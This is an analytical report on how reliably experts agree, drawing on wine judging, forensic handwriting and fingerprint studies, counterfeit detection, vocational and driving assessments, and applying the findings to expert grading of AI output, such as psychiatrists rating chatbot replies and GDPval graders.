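In general, experts agreed with themselves more than with each other. This is almost mathematically guaranteed, because if two judges are equally noisy and their random errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores cannot exceed the correlation between one judge's first and second scores. The size of the gap is more informative because it shows how much of the disagreement between experts is stable.

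For wine, the two averages give a rough breakdown of the variation in one judge's scores, leaving out severity, which correlations ignore. About 34% reflects opinions the judges share. Another 16% (0.50 minus 0.34) reflects pattern differences, which recur when the same judge tastes the wine again but aren't shared with other judges. The remaining 50% is occasion variation. These proportions are approximate because the averages combine studies of different judges and wines. The 34% may also include biases the judges share.

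Wine judges stand out more for inconsistency than for disagreement. Their agreement of 0.34 is close to the lowest figure among the other six professions, 0.37, but their self-consistency is far below all six. The profession with agreement of 0.37 must have had a self-consistency of at least 0.70, so pattern differences accounted for at least 33% of the variation in its experts' scores, twice the share in wine. Asking one of those experts to judge an item again would not reveal these differences, but asking a colleague might.

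This affects how far the wine results apply to AI work. A lawyer who grades legal memos may well repeat their own scores more reliably than a wine judge does, but still disagree with other lawyers as much as wine judges disagree with each other.

### Why experts agree more about poor work

Hodgson's State Fair judges were most likely to give a wine the identical score again when they had rejected it. In his study of 13 competitions, awards at different competitions had a slight positive correlation overall, but a gold at one did not detectably raise a wine's chance of a gold at another. Judges at different competitions therefore probably agreed mainly about the weaker wines too, unless the analysis of golds missed a small effect.

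This would make sense, because one serious fault is enough for judges to give a wine a low score, while judging good wines means weighing one merit against another. Suppose wine A scores 9 for aroma and 5 for structure, wine B scores 5 and 9, and wine C scores 2 for both. Two judges will disagree about whether A or B is better if one cares more about aroma and the other about structure, but both will put C last.

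But some of the apparent agreement about poor wines may be due to chance. If two competitions each gave gold to 15% of entries and nothing to 45%, all at random, the second would on average give gold to only 15% of the first one's gold medallists, but it would reject 45% of the wines that the first rejected. A fair comparison would calculate kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, separately for each award.

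Experts may also find it harder to spot a fault in AI output, such as a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph, than a fault in wine, such as a smell of vinegar. The three evaluators who compared a chatbot's advice on medicines with physicians' advice agreed far less about which replies contained factual errors than about which reply was better.

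## How often authenticators are right when the answer is known

Authenticators decide whether a letter, a banknote or a painting is what it appears to be. These questions have right answers, so researchers can test authenticators on items whose answers are already known. If many experts judge each item, and researchers repeat some items later without warning, a single test measures accuracy, agreement between experts and each expert's self-consistency. Wine competitions can show that judges disagree but not which of them is right, because nobody knows a wine's true score.

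### Handwriting examiners

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) reports what was then the largest such test on handwriting. The researchers recruited 86 practising examiners, half of whom had at least 16 years' experience, and assigned each of them 100 comparisons over about ten months. Each comparison was between one piece of writing of unknown origin and up to five samples by a known person. That person had written the unknown piece in 44 of the 100 comparisons, but the examiners did not know this number.

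The researchers made the different-writer sets hard on purpose. They looked for people with similar handwriting, dropped the pairs that examiners on their own team found easy, and included some twins. The table, which leaves out repeats, shows how often the examiners chose each of the five possible verdicts.

| Verdict | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---|---|
| Written by this person | 54.0% | 3.1% |
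| Probably written by this person | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written by this person | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written by this person | 1.1% | 29.6% |

The examiners leaned toward the correct answer in 88.3% of same-writer trials and 77.4% of different-writer trials. They made a definite false match in 3.1% of different-writer trials, or 7.9% if "probably" answers are included.

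In this study, examiners declared a definite match for 3.1% of the documents that the known person did not write, but 6.9% of their definite matches were wrong. The second figure depends on what share of the documents the known person wrote. If that person wrote only 100 of 1,000 documents, then at the study's rates examiners would declare about 54 true matches and 28 false ones, so about a third of their definite matches would be wrong.

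Ten of each examiner's 100 sets were blind repeats, usually about 70 sets after the original. Examiners gave exactly the same verdict 68% of the time and came within one step of it 92% of the time. In 1% of cases they went from one definite verdict to the opposite one. Of the 47 examiners who completed all ten repeats, only one repeated every verdict exactly.

Different examiners agreed much less. Two of them gave the same verdict on a set 40.4% of the time and came within one step 84.5% of the time. Given how often they used each verdict, chance alone would produce about 22% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.24. For the same-writer sets alone, kappa is about 0.08, even though 88.3% of the examiners' verdicts on those sets pointed to the right answer. They mostly disagreed about how sure to be. Kappa was low because those sets all had the same true answer, just as an ICC is low when all the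 items are similar.

The gap between 68% and 40% suggests that examiners differed in consistent ways, although the comparison is rough because the repeats covered only 20 of the 180 sets. Three examiners never gave a definite verdict, while one gave only definite verdicts and was wrong only twice. But agreement hardly changed when Hicklin and colleagues excluded examiners who avoided some of the verdicts, so most of the differences must have been subtler.

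### Where the false matches came from

Examiners also rated how difficult each comparison was, and they rated most of those that led to a definite false match as easy or very easy. One set of twins' handwriting produced 23 false matches, counting repeats. Examiners rated 19 of those comparisons easy or very easy and none difficult.

A laboratory that asked for a second opinion only on difficult cases would miss most of its false matches. This doesn't prove that examiners were less accurate on comparisons they found easy. They gave a definite verdict on 88% of the comparisons in the easiest category and only 10% in the hardest, so most definite verdicts, right or wrong, were likely to come from comparisons they found easy.

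Forty-two of the 86 examiners made at least one definite false match, but eight of them made 61 of the 114 false matches. If all the examiners had been equally prone to error and had done the same number of comparisons, the eight with the most false matches would have made only about 29.

The examiner with the highest false-match rate, who came from a group with less formal training, declared a match in 24% of different-writer trials. Three of those sets were repeated, and the examiner made the same mistake on all three. This suggests a bias towards declaring matches, which would have looked like reliability in a blind repeat test. The same examiner identified 92% of the true matches, compared with an average of 54%, and so would have ranked among the best on a test with only same-writer sets.

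In 20 cases, an examiner who had made a false match later saw the same set again, and the examiner repeated the error in eight. A different examiner made the same definite false match only 7.9% of the time and said "probably written" another 11.7% of the time. A colleague therefore seems to be a better check than a second look by the same examiner, though the comparison exaggerates the difference because seven of the eight repeated errors involved twins.

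Between 31 and 48 examiners judged each set. When more than half of them chose the same verdict, the majority was never wrong. But only 63% of same-writer sets and 41% of different-writer sets had a majority, and for two sets the majority verdict was "no conclusion". Using the most common verdict instead gives an answer for nearly every set, but that answer was wrong for one of them, the twins' set with 23 false matches, where it was "probably written by this person". A laboratory with two or three examiners per case has far fewer opinions to combine.

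### The dispute over the error rate

The US Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that judges could consider error rates when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, according to *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*. The choice of error rate can therefore affect whether a jury hears from an examiner. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) gave two reasons for arguing that an error rate of 3.1% was too low. The first was that examiners who reach no conclusion have not made a judgement, so those trials should not count towards the total. The second was that jurors give "probably" as much weight as a definite match, so a wrong "probably" does as much harm.

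Each argument changes the calculation, and together they triple the rate:

| | All different-writer trials | Leaving out "no conclusion" |
|---|---|---|
| Definite false matches | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Definite and probable false matches | 7.9% | 9.3% |

Kukucka put the last figure at 8.2%. In their *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin and colleagues corrected it to 9.3%, which their appendix had already given. They objected to treating any one figure as the error rate, because examiners use "probably" when the evidence is weaker. They also disputed that the research on jurors supported Kukucka's claim.

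Kukucka also suggested that some examiners declined to judge certain sets, and calculated a rate of 9.1% for those who judged them all. Hicklin and colleagues replied that examiners could not choose their sets, and that the sets were assigned in an order that kept the difficulty representative even for people who stopped halfway. This answers the suspicion that examiners skipped the hard sets.

The rest of the dispute is about definitions. The higher figures are more relevant to AI work, because a grader who must pass or fail every output cannot answer "no conclusion". The handwriting examiners reached no conclusion in 14.7% of different-writer trials. If they had been forced to guess in those, they would have been wrong in about 15% of all different-writer trials (7.9% plus half of 14.7%).

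### Fingerprint examiners after seven months

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, tested whether examiners would repeat their own decisions after a longer interval. In an earlier test, 169 examiners had each compared about 100 pairs of prints, each pair matching the kind of print left at a crime scene against one taken from a known person. Seven months later, 72 of the examiners each judged 25 of their original pairs again, without knowing they had seen them before.

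They repeated about 90% of their decisions, both when they had declared a match and when they had ruled one out. Most changes were to or from "inconclusive".

On the first test, examiners declared a false match in only 0.1% of different-finger comparisons, but they wrongly ruled out 7.5% of true matches, and 85% of examiners did this at least once. In a retest, examiners repeated none of the four false matches they saw again, but 30% of the 226 wrong exclusions. Ulery and colleagues estimated that a different examiner would have repeated 19% of those exclusions, so here too a different examiner was a better check than the same examiner looking again.

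Much of the disagreement between fingerprint examiners came from individual examiners deciding differently on different occasions. When the two prints came from different fingers, examiners contradicted their own earlier decisions about 70% as often as they contradicted one another. The handwriting examiners contradicted themselves just over half as often as they contradicted one another (32% against 60%).

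The fingerprint data also help show how much inconsistency a blind repeat misses when it comes soon after the original, a question Hodgson's wine tests left open. During the first test, some examiners saw the same crime-scene print twice, typically about a week apart. They made the same decision about whether the print was good enough to support a match 92.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% after seven months. Most of the inconsistency therefore appeared within about a week, even though some examiners may have recognised a print.

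Difficulty ratings predicted consistency better than they predicted false matches in handwriting. Examiners repeated 92% of the matches they had rated medium or easier and 69% of those they had rated difficult. But the ratings did not predict which wrong exclusions an examiner would repeat.

### Banknotes and rare fakes

In *Finding counterfeited banknotes*, van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes (2020) showed images of 60 euro notes to 14 counterfeit specialists from central banks and 63 members of the public. Twenty of the notes were counterfeits that had fooled at least one person. Each note appeared for half a second, for one second and for up to ten seconds. In a second experiment, 10 specialists and 30 members of the public handled the actual notes, with or without a blindfold.

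The researchers measured performance with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which separates the ability to recognise fakes from a general readiness to call things fake:

d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of genuine notes called fake)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who identifies 80% of the fakes and 20% of the genuine notes as fake scores 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. Someone who identifies half of the fakes and half of the genuine notes as fake scores 0.

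The specialists did much better than the public in both experiments. Members of the public who saw an image of a note for half a second scored 0.86, equivalent to being right about 67% of the time on both fake and genuine notes. Longer viewing made no clear difference to either group, but touch helped. Members of the public who could both see and feel the notes scored about 1.8 when they handled them briefly and 2.4 when they had up to ten seconds, equivalent to being right about 82% and 88% of the time.

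A third of the notes in these experiments were fake, whereas the counterfeits removed from circulation in 2018 amounted to about 0.003% of the genuine euro notes in use. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and Michael Van Wert, people searching images were more than four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of images contained one as when half did. Van der Horst and colleagues, who cite that experiment, expected the same effect with banknotes but did not vary the share of fakes.

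In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) varied the share of fingerprint pairs that came from different people. They gave 100 pairs to 116 forensic science students and 108 people with no training. When half the pairs came from different people, participants wrongly called 45% of those pairs matches. When only a tenth did, the error rate rose to 70%. The effect was no smaller for the students than for the novices.

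Participants had become more willing to answer "match", but no worse at telling prints apart. They therefore missed fewer true matches (13% instead of 29%) but also detected fewer non-matching pairs (30% instead of 55%). Their overall accuracy rose from 63% to about 81%, which on its own would suggest that they had improved. However, answering "match" every time would have scored 90%, because 90% of the pairs matched.

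Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent this. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) asked people to compare a face with the photo on an identity card. In their first experiment, 24 participants had at least a year's experience of checking cards and 54 had none. Both groups accepted more fakes when only 10% of the cards were fake than when half were. They also found no difference between professionals and others in two further experiments. Growns and colleagues report that earlier attempts to prevent the effect, such as warning people or letting them correct their answers, have mostly failed.

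Expectations may have a similar effect even when the true share of fakes stays the same. In *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* (2021), van der Horst and colleagues told 422 members of the public that a third, half or two thirds of the notes in a block were fake, when half always were. People who expected more fakes caught slightly more of them but also tended to reject more genuine notes.

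The same problem could affect experts who grade AI work. If a doctor reads hundreds of AI replies and only a few contain a dangerous error, the doctor may come to expect sound replies and miss some of the dangerous ones. A known-answer test in which half the replies were dangerous would then overstate how well the doctor catches them in practice.

### Art experts and forgers

Art connoisseurs decide who painted a picture largely by eye, and a lot of money can depend on their verdict. Yet there appears to be no published blind trial of connoisseurs judging a mix of genuine paintings and known forgeries. The evidence about their accuracy consists mainly of famous failures.

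In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch painting, called a newly discovered *Supper at Emmaus* a masterpiece by Vermeer, and a Rotterdam museum soon acquired it. Han van Meegeren, a Dutch forger, had painted it. He confessed in 1945, after the authorities arrested him for selling another supposed Vermeer that had ended up with Hermann Göring. He then painted one more "Vermeer" under supervision to prove his skill.

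Wolfgang Beltracchi, a German forger, painted in the style of early twentieth-century artists and invented a family collection to explain where the paintings came from. Specialists vouched for several of them. The scheme collapsed after a laboratory found titanium white in a painting supposedly made by Heinrich Campendonk in 1914, before artists used that pigment. A court in Cologne convicted Beltracchi in 2011.

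These cases prove that eminent experts can be badly wrong, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Suppose an expert certified seven pictures that turned out to be forgeries. The miss rate is 50% if the expert examined 14 forgeries in total and rejected the rest, but 1% if the expert examined 700. Nobody keeps a full record of the forgeries that experts rejected, and forgeries that experts certified still count as successes until someone discovers them. The famous cases are also unlikely to be typical, because a forgery that an expert rejects on sight seldom makes the news.

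The experts had also seen or heard a story about where each of these pictures came from, so their mistakes may reflect trust in the story as well as poor judgment of the paintings themselves. Once experts had accepted *Supper at Emmaus*, they could compare van Meegeren's later forgeries with it and find a convincing resemblance, so their agreement about those forgeries would reflect a shared bias.

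### Old and new violins

Researchers have also run blind trials with violinists, many of whom believe that instruments by Stradivari and other old Italian makers sound better than new ones. After a small first study in a hotel room, Fritz, Curtin and colleagues gave ten renowned soloists two 75-minute sessions, one in a rehearsal room and one in a concert hall, for *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014). The soloists wore dark goggles so that they could not identify the violins by sight.

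Six of the ten violinists chose a new violin to replace their own for an imaginary concert tour. When the violinists guessed whether violins were old or new, they did no better than chance. ArtsJournal reports 31 right guesses and 33 wrong ones.

Laurie Niles, the editor of a violinists' website, objected in *Violinists can't tell a Strad from a new violin* (2014) that the soloists did their guessing in seven minutes at the end of the last session, with 30 seconds for each instrument. They may have been tired, and many players say it takes years to learn what an old Italian violin can do. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that soloists can't recognise an old violin at once than that they couldn't learn to.

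A later experiment partly met the objection about familiarity by having seven soloists play their own violins behind a screen. Fritz and colleagues reported it in *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (2017). The 39 listeners whose answers counted included violinists and violin makers, but only 122 of their 273 guesses about age (44.7%) were right. Most guesses were wrong for two of the violins, one old and one new, so a majority vote would have been wrong about both. Majorities did well in the handwriting study because most individual verdicts leaned toward the right answer.

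The violin experiments also show that people can agree on a violin's quality even when they cannot identify its origin. In a New York hall, 82 listeners compared new violins with Stradivaris, and the soloists' preferences matched the audience's average preference almost 90% of the time. However, it is easier to agree with the average of a large group than with one other person.

### Why quality is harder to judge

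Authentication has an advantage over judging quality because everyone is answering the same question. Two handwriting examiners may weigh the evidence differently, but they mean the same thing by "written by this person", so if they reach opposite verdicts, at least one must be wrong, and a test can show which. The psychiatrists who scored AI replies for "boundaries" disagreed partly about what the word required, so two who scored a reply differently may both have had sound reasons.

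When the true answer is known, researchers can also identify individual experts who are prone to error. In the handwriting study, one examiner made false matches in 24% of the trials where the writers were different. Without known answers, that examiner might have just seemed unusually decisive.

Even with this advantage, two handwriting examiners gave the same verdict on a five-step scale only 40% of the time. Experts scoring the quality of similar AI replies probably wouldn't do much better, though the handwriting sets were deliberately hard and some AI replies are plainly good or bad.

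Parts of AI work can still have a known answer. Organisers could plant a wrong dose in some replies to patients, or an invented case in some legal memos, and count how many the experts catch. The planted errors would need to be about as rare as real ones. This test would measure how well experts find those errors, but not whether they are right when they judge one sound reply to be better than another.

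## What records and retests show about trade assessors

Trade assessors decide whether hairdressers, electricians and other workers are skilled enough to be certified. Like many people who grade AI output, they apply written criteria to work that can be good in many ways. Their disagreements are harder to interpret than those of handwriting examiners, because the quality of a worker's performance can vary between assessments. A hairdresser may plait one client's hair well and the next client's badly, so two assessors who watch on different days can reach opposite verdicts and both be right.

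### How an assessor reaches a verdict

*On the reliability of results in vocational assessment* (Harth and Hemker, 2011) describes how assessors judged candidates for England's National Vocational Qualifications (NVQs). An assessor watched the candidate at work, asked questions, and recorded "competent" or "not yet competent" against a list of criteria. For a beginner's unit on plaiting hair, the assessor had to watch on at least three occasions and see, among other things, five cornrows and a French plait. The criteria included parting the hair cleanly and keeping an even tension. Assessors could not watch everything an electrician did, so they also examined a portfolio of photographs, site plans and statements from managers and colleagues.

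Candidates had to meet every criterion, but they could try as often as they liked. The formal assessment usually took place only when both the assessor and the candidate expected a pass, so most verdicts were passes. A second person at the same college or employer, called an internal verifier, checked a sample of the assessor's verdicts. An external verifier, who worked for the organisation that awarded the certificate, checked a sample of both their decisions.

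### The City & Guilds records

City & Guilds, one of the largest awarding organisations, carried out the study for Ofqual, the English exams regulator. Harth and Hemker collected records that training centres already held, containing 20,885 verdicts by assessors on 324 candidates for three qualifications, one for electricians and two for hairdressers. They had to discard many other records because the forms had no place to record what a candidate had not yet achieved.

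A verifier had responded to about a quarter of the verdicts. The table shows how often the verifier agreed, and the resulting kappa.

| | Electricians | Hairdressers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts with a verifier's response | 2,114 | 3,549 |
| Verifier agreed | 90.4% | 99.1% |
| Verifier agreed, with comments | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| Verifier disagreed | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Kappa, if comments count as agreement | 0.76 | 0.98 |
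| Kappa, if only full agreement counts | 0.61 | 0.95 |

Harth and Hemker concluded that these qualifications were likely to be very reliable. A later journal article, *On the reliability of vocational workplace-based certifications* (2013), also describes the reliability estimates as high and acknowledges that City & Guilds was studying its own qualifications.

The main weakness is that the verifiers usually knew what the assessor had decided. On their report form they stated whether they agreed with the assessor's verdict, and on other records they had signed off the verdict. A verifier who signed every form without reading the portfolio would produce 100% agreement and a kappa of 1, because kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for copying. *Reliability issues in competence-based assessment* (Harth and van Rijn, 2010) had already noted criticism that verification was becoming a "tick-box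 exercise", partly because of limits on time and money.

Nobody knows how many verdicts the verifiers reconsidered from scratch. Suppose they did so for one in five and approved the rest without changes. If independent assessors would agree 80% of the time, the records would show 96% agreement (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 100%), the same rate as for the electricians.

High pass rates also account for much of the electricians' 96% agreement figure. Assessors passed 89% and verifiers 93%, so chance would produce about 84% agreement. The kappa of 0.76 is uncertain because Harth and Hemker took the pass rates and the agreement rate from different sets of records. The assessors' pass rate includes thousands of verdicts that no verifier checked. If assessors and verifiers had both passed 97% of the cases that verifiers checked, the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.33.

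Chance cannot explain the hairdressing assessors' figures in the same way. Their records pair each verdict with the verifier's response. Verifiers agreed with all 41 of the outright fails they checked, and kappa calculated from these pairs alone stays above 0.9. Either the hairdressing assessors were far more reliable than any other experts described so far, or the verifiers seldom challenged them.

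Harth and Hemker accept that the verdicts may not have been independent, but they give a reason why the electricians' kappa could be too low. Verifiers often saw a portfolio some time after the assessor did, when the candidate had added more evidence. In 17 cases the assessor had recorded a fail and the verifier a pass. This is a fair point, but we still don't know how often the verifiers would have disagreed if they had not known the first verdict.

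The study also found that electricians' results were consistent across units, with coefficients above 0.95. The coefficients fell as low as 0.65 when missing results were counted as fails, but Harth and Hemker considered counting them that way too harsh. Both sets of figures are weak evidence about assessors, because a lenient assessor who judged all of a candidate's units would raise all the results and make the units look more consistent.

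### Assessors who judged the same portfolios separately

Assessors have disagreed more in trials where several of them judged the same evidence. *How can NVQ assessors' judgements be standardised?* (Greatorex and Shannon, 2003) describes a trial by Murphy and colleagues (1995) that covered trades such as bricklaying and vehicle maintenance. Between three and seven assessors judged each of 35 units from candidates' portfolios. For 16 of the units, at least one assessor said "competent" and another said "not yet competent".

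Splits can be common even when each assessor is fairly consistent, because several assessors have many chances to disagree. If five assessors judge a unit and each has a 12% chance of departing from the usual verdict, they will be split 47% of the time, about as often as in the trial. Any two of them would agree 79% of the time, which is well below the 96% in the electricians' records and close to the 80% in the example of verifiers who rechecked one verdict in five.

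Greatorex and Shannon asked ten assessors to judge the same 16 portfolios for a retail qualification. At least half the assessors judged each candidate not yet competent, but they sometimes disagreed about the verdict and often gave different reasons for it. Nearly all the assessors they interviewed had said their centre had an agreed interpretation of the standards, but assessors at both centres differed over what "observed on three occasions" meant.

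These trials may overstate the disagreement in normal practice, because assessors who see only a portfolio can't question the candidate about a gap in it. Still, the trials cast doubt on whether detailed criteria are enough to make assessors agree. According to *Two heads are better than one*, detailed written standards were the main safeguard for the reliability of NVQs, and the education researcher Alison Wolf called the faith in those standards a fallacy. She argued that assessors also rely on professional judgement and on contact with one another.

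Assessors can also share a bias, which no measure of agreement would detect. Michael Eraut and colleagues at Sussex University surveyed 1,200 NVQ assessors in construction, engineering and business administration. Nearly 40% of them, and 48% of nearly 100 external verifiers, admitted passing candidates who were below standard, according to Times Higher Education's *NVQs suffer a skills blow* (1996). One assessor looked at paintwork from a metre away, asked the students whether they were happy with it, and often passed students who said they weren't.

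### Twelve markers and thirty electricians

A written exam makes it easier to get independent verdicts, because organisers can photocopy the answers. *Reliability of Vocational Assessment* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) studied a City & Guilds exam for qualified electricians who wanted to become supervisors. The exam had 26 questions and a pass mark of 94 out of 150. Twelve markers each marked the same 30 randomly selected scripts.

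The markers ranked the candidates in almost the same order, with an average correlation of 0.97, although their total marks for a single script sometimes differed by 10 to 20. These differences had little effect on the order because the candidates' scores ranged from below 40 to above 120. One marker was noticeably more lenient than the rest but put the scripts in much the same order.

These differences mattered most near the pass mark of 94. When a script's total was within two or three marks of it, the 12 markers split about evenly on whether to pass it. They all agreed on the other scripts. The average mark among all 2,401 candidates was 83.7, with a standard deviation of 22.5. If the marks followed a bell curve, roughly one candidate in ten was close enough to the pass mark for the result to depend on the marker.

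Most of the uncertainty about a candidate's ability came from the candidate and the questions. On the longer questions, differences in how strictly markers graded accounted for less than 1% of the variation in marks. Differences in candidates' overall performance accounted for 25%, and another 55% came from individual candidates doing well on some questions and badly on others. The examiners thought this reflected the electricians' experience, since someone who had worked only in houses might struggle with a question about a factory.

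A second marker would therefore have helped very little. Johnson and colleagues estimated that it would cut the margin of error on the longer-question section from 18 marks to 17.1, and they recommended adding questions instead.

Expert graders of AI work are unlikely to agree as closely as these markers. The marking scheme mostly awarded single marks for specific technical points, so the markers were usually checking for an expected answer. They also knew that the 30 scripts belonged to a study, which may have made them more careful. They judged electricians' written answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well assessors agree when they watch an electrician install a circuit.

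### Learner drivers who took the test twice

The British driving test is closer to an NVQ assessment, because an examiner watches a performance and decides whether it is good enough. In a study at 20 test centres in late 1998, researchers recruited 366 learners who had already booked a driving test and gave them a second one within a few days. Neither the learners nor the second examiner knew the first result. *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test* (Baughan and Simpson, 1999) first reported the study, and *Driving Tests* (Baughan and Sexton) gives the outcomes.

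| | Passed second test | Failed second test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed first test | 80 | 57 | 137 |
| Failed first test | 75 | 154 | 229 |
| Total | 155 | 211 | 366 |

The two results matched for 234 of the 366 learners, or 64%. With pass rates of 37% and 42%, chance would produce 52% agreement, so kappa is (0.64 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.25. A third of the learners who failed the first test passed the second, and more than two fifths of those who passed the first failed the second.

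A kappa this low might suggest that examiners are unreliable, but Baughan and Sexton attributed most of the inconsistency to the learners. A single serious or dangerous fault means failure, and many learners take the test when they are only just good enough to pass on a good day. Baughan and Sexton illustrated the effect with a simple model in which faults occur at random around each learner's average rate. The chance of a pass is then the chance of making no serious fault:

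chance of passing = e^(−average number of serious faults per test)

Learners who average one serious fault per test have a 37% chance of passing. If they take the test twice, they will pass both times 13.5% of the time and fail both times 40% of the time, so their results will match only 53.5% of the time, even if the examiners never make a mistake. Results match more often for very good and very bad drivers. They match 83% of the time for learners who average one serious fault in ten tests, and 90% for those who average three per test.

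Variation of this kind could account for the whole result. Suppose half the learners have a 65% chance of passing on any given day and the other half have a 15% chance. Perfect examiners would then pass 40% of them, give the same result on both attempts in 64.5% of cases, and have a kappa of 0.26. All three figures are close to those in the study. Less variable learners combined with less reliable examiners could produce the same table, so this doesn't prove that the examiners were perfect.

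Separating the two explanations requires two examiners to judge the same drive. Baughan and Sexton report that two examiners sharing a car for check tests agreed very closely on who should pass. This is the main evidence for blaming the learners, but the paper gives no figures and does not say whether the examiners could see each other's marks. Social pressure may also have contributed to the agreement. When Eraut and colleagues watched NVQ assessors from the same centre, the assessors generally agreed, but the researchers suspected that they felt unable to disagree in front of visitors.

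In a Norwegian study, however, two examiners evaluated each candidate on a route around the city of Moss, and their evaluations differed by a statistically significant amount (Bjørnskau, 2003). The examiner's gender and experience seemed to explain the differences best. A statistically significant difference can still be small, so this does not contradict the British finding, but it is a reason not to assume that examiners add no noise.

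### A low correlation in California

*An Evaluation of California's Commercial Driver License Drive Test* (Clarke, 1995) appears to show that examiners hardly agree. California's motor vehicle department twice tested 131 applicants for licences to drive lorries, buses and other commercial vehicles. About half drove the same route with a different examiner each time, and the correlation between their two scores was 0.28. The others drove two different routes with the same examiner, and the correlation was 0.51.

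Clarke calls the 0.28 "interrater reliability" and attributes the remaining 72% of the variation to differences in examiners' scoring or to measurement and sampling error. But the two examiners judged separate drives, because the department worried about insurance and some vehicles had no room for a second examiner. A driver who hesitated at a junction only on the first drive would have lowered the correlation even if both examiners had scored perfectly.

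The comparison with 0.51 is some evidence that the examiners mattered, because the correlation was higher when the examiner stayed the same, even though the route changed. However, an examiner who remembered a driver's first score might have given a similar one the second time. With only about 65 drivers in each group, a gap of this size could also be due to chance.

Both correlations are probably lower than they would have been for all applicants. Clarke left out the 43 of 174 drivers whom an examiner disqualified for a dangerous manoeuvre. The remaining drivers were more alike, which lowers a correlation just as it lowers an ICC.

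Clarke also reviews other tests for commercial drivers, in which examiners agreed much better. In one Canadian test, the correlation between examiners was 0.65, falling to 0.43 when both the examiner and the route changed. A test that focused on a few important skills, such as watching traffic and controlling speed, had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. California's 0.28 is therefore a poor guide to how closely two competent examiners would agree about one drive.

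### What this means for testing AI systems

Like a learner driver, an AI system can perform differently from one test to the next. Many systems give a different answer each time they are asked the same question, so two experts who each ask it may be judging different work. If they disagree, the cause could be the experts, the system or both.

Saving the answer removes this ambiguity. Suppose an AI system answers a question acceptably 80% of the time. The table shows how often two experts would give the same pass/fail verdict, assuming their mistakes are independent.

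| | Both judge one saved answer | Each judges a new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts are never wrong | 100% | 68% |
| Each expert is wrong 10% of the time | 82% | 62% |

When a retest uses new answers from the system, more accurate experts would raise agreement only from 62% to 68%, because most of the disagreement comes from the system. A researcher who saw only the 62% might spend money on training the experts and gain very little. When a retest uses a saved answer, all of the disagreement comes from the experts.

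A single saved answer is a poor test of an AI system, just as one drive is a poor test of a learner. Even if a panel of doctors correctly agrees that a chatbot's reply is safe, the next patient who asks the same question may receive a dangerous one. Researchers can measure how much both the experts and the system vary by saving several answers to each question and having every expert judge all of them. Differences between verdicts on the same answer show the variation among experts, while differences between the average verdicts on answers to the same question mostly reflect the system's inconsistency.

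The three psychiatrists all rated the same saved AI replies about mental health, so none of their disagreement can have come from the chatbots' inconsistency.

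## How far experts agree when they judge AI output

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how closely qualified people agree about AI output. Their results range from almost no agreement to nearly the level reached by the markers of the electricians' exam. The differences between the studies help explain when expert verdicts are reliable.

### Psychiatrists and mental health replies

In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies about mental health and agreed little, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.269 for a single judge. Yet they had spent 90 minutes together beforehand reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings, and they had a written description of every point on each five-point scale. They scored eight qualities of each reply without knowing which of four AI models had written it.

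The ICC for a single quality ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clear a reply was about the AI's limitations) to 0.295 for active listening, with an average of about 0.21. The pooled figure of 0.269 is higher than six of the eight separate ones, probably because it also counts the psychiatrists' agreement that some qualities deserved higher scores than others.

The ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended to rise and fall together, if only weakly. Jafari and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203, which they took to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But alpha can turn negative just because judges differ in severity. If three judges gave every reply a 4, a 3 and a 2 respectively, alpha would be about −0.5, although they never ranked two replies in opposite orders. The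 psychiatrists did differ in severity, with average scores for boundaries ranging from 2.13 to 3.82.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about some of the most dangerous topics. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean, in scale points. Scores of 3, 4 and 4 give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The average was 0.60 for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Replies that might reinforce hallucinations had a marginally higher average than those about suicide (0.602 against 0.598), although the paper's abstract lists suicide and self-harm as the highest.

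The gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 points. It is statistically significant, but it compares opposite ends of a list of ten categories, which will differ partly by chance. Disagreement also didn't rise steadily with the severity of the user's condition, since it was slightly lower for moderate cases than for mild ones. Still, the data are evidence against the hope that experts agree most when a mistake would do the most harm.

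### Professionals comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built from real professional work, used comparisons instead of scores. The 220 published tasks come from 44 occupations and would take a professional about seven hours each on average. The work to be judged includes spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Graders from the same occupation saw unlabelled work by an AI model and by a human professional, and said which was better or called it a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

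Two graders of the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, by this formula:

agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

A grader gives a score of 1 if they prefer the AI's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Two graders with opposite preferences have an agreement of 0, but they get half credit if only one of them calls a tie. Because of this half credit, graders with an average agreement of 71% may have given the same verdict much less often. They did so in only 42% of cases if all their disagreements were between a tie and a preference, and in 71% if they never called a tie.

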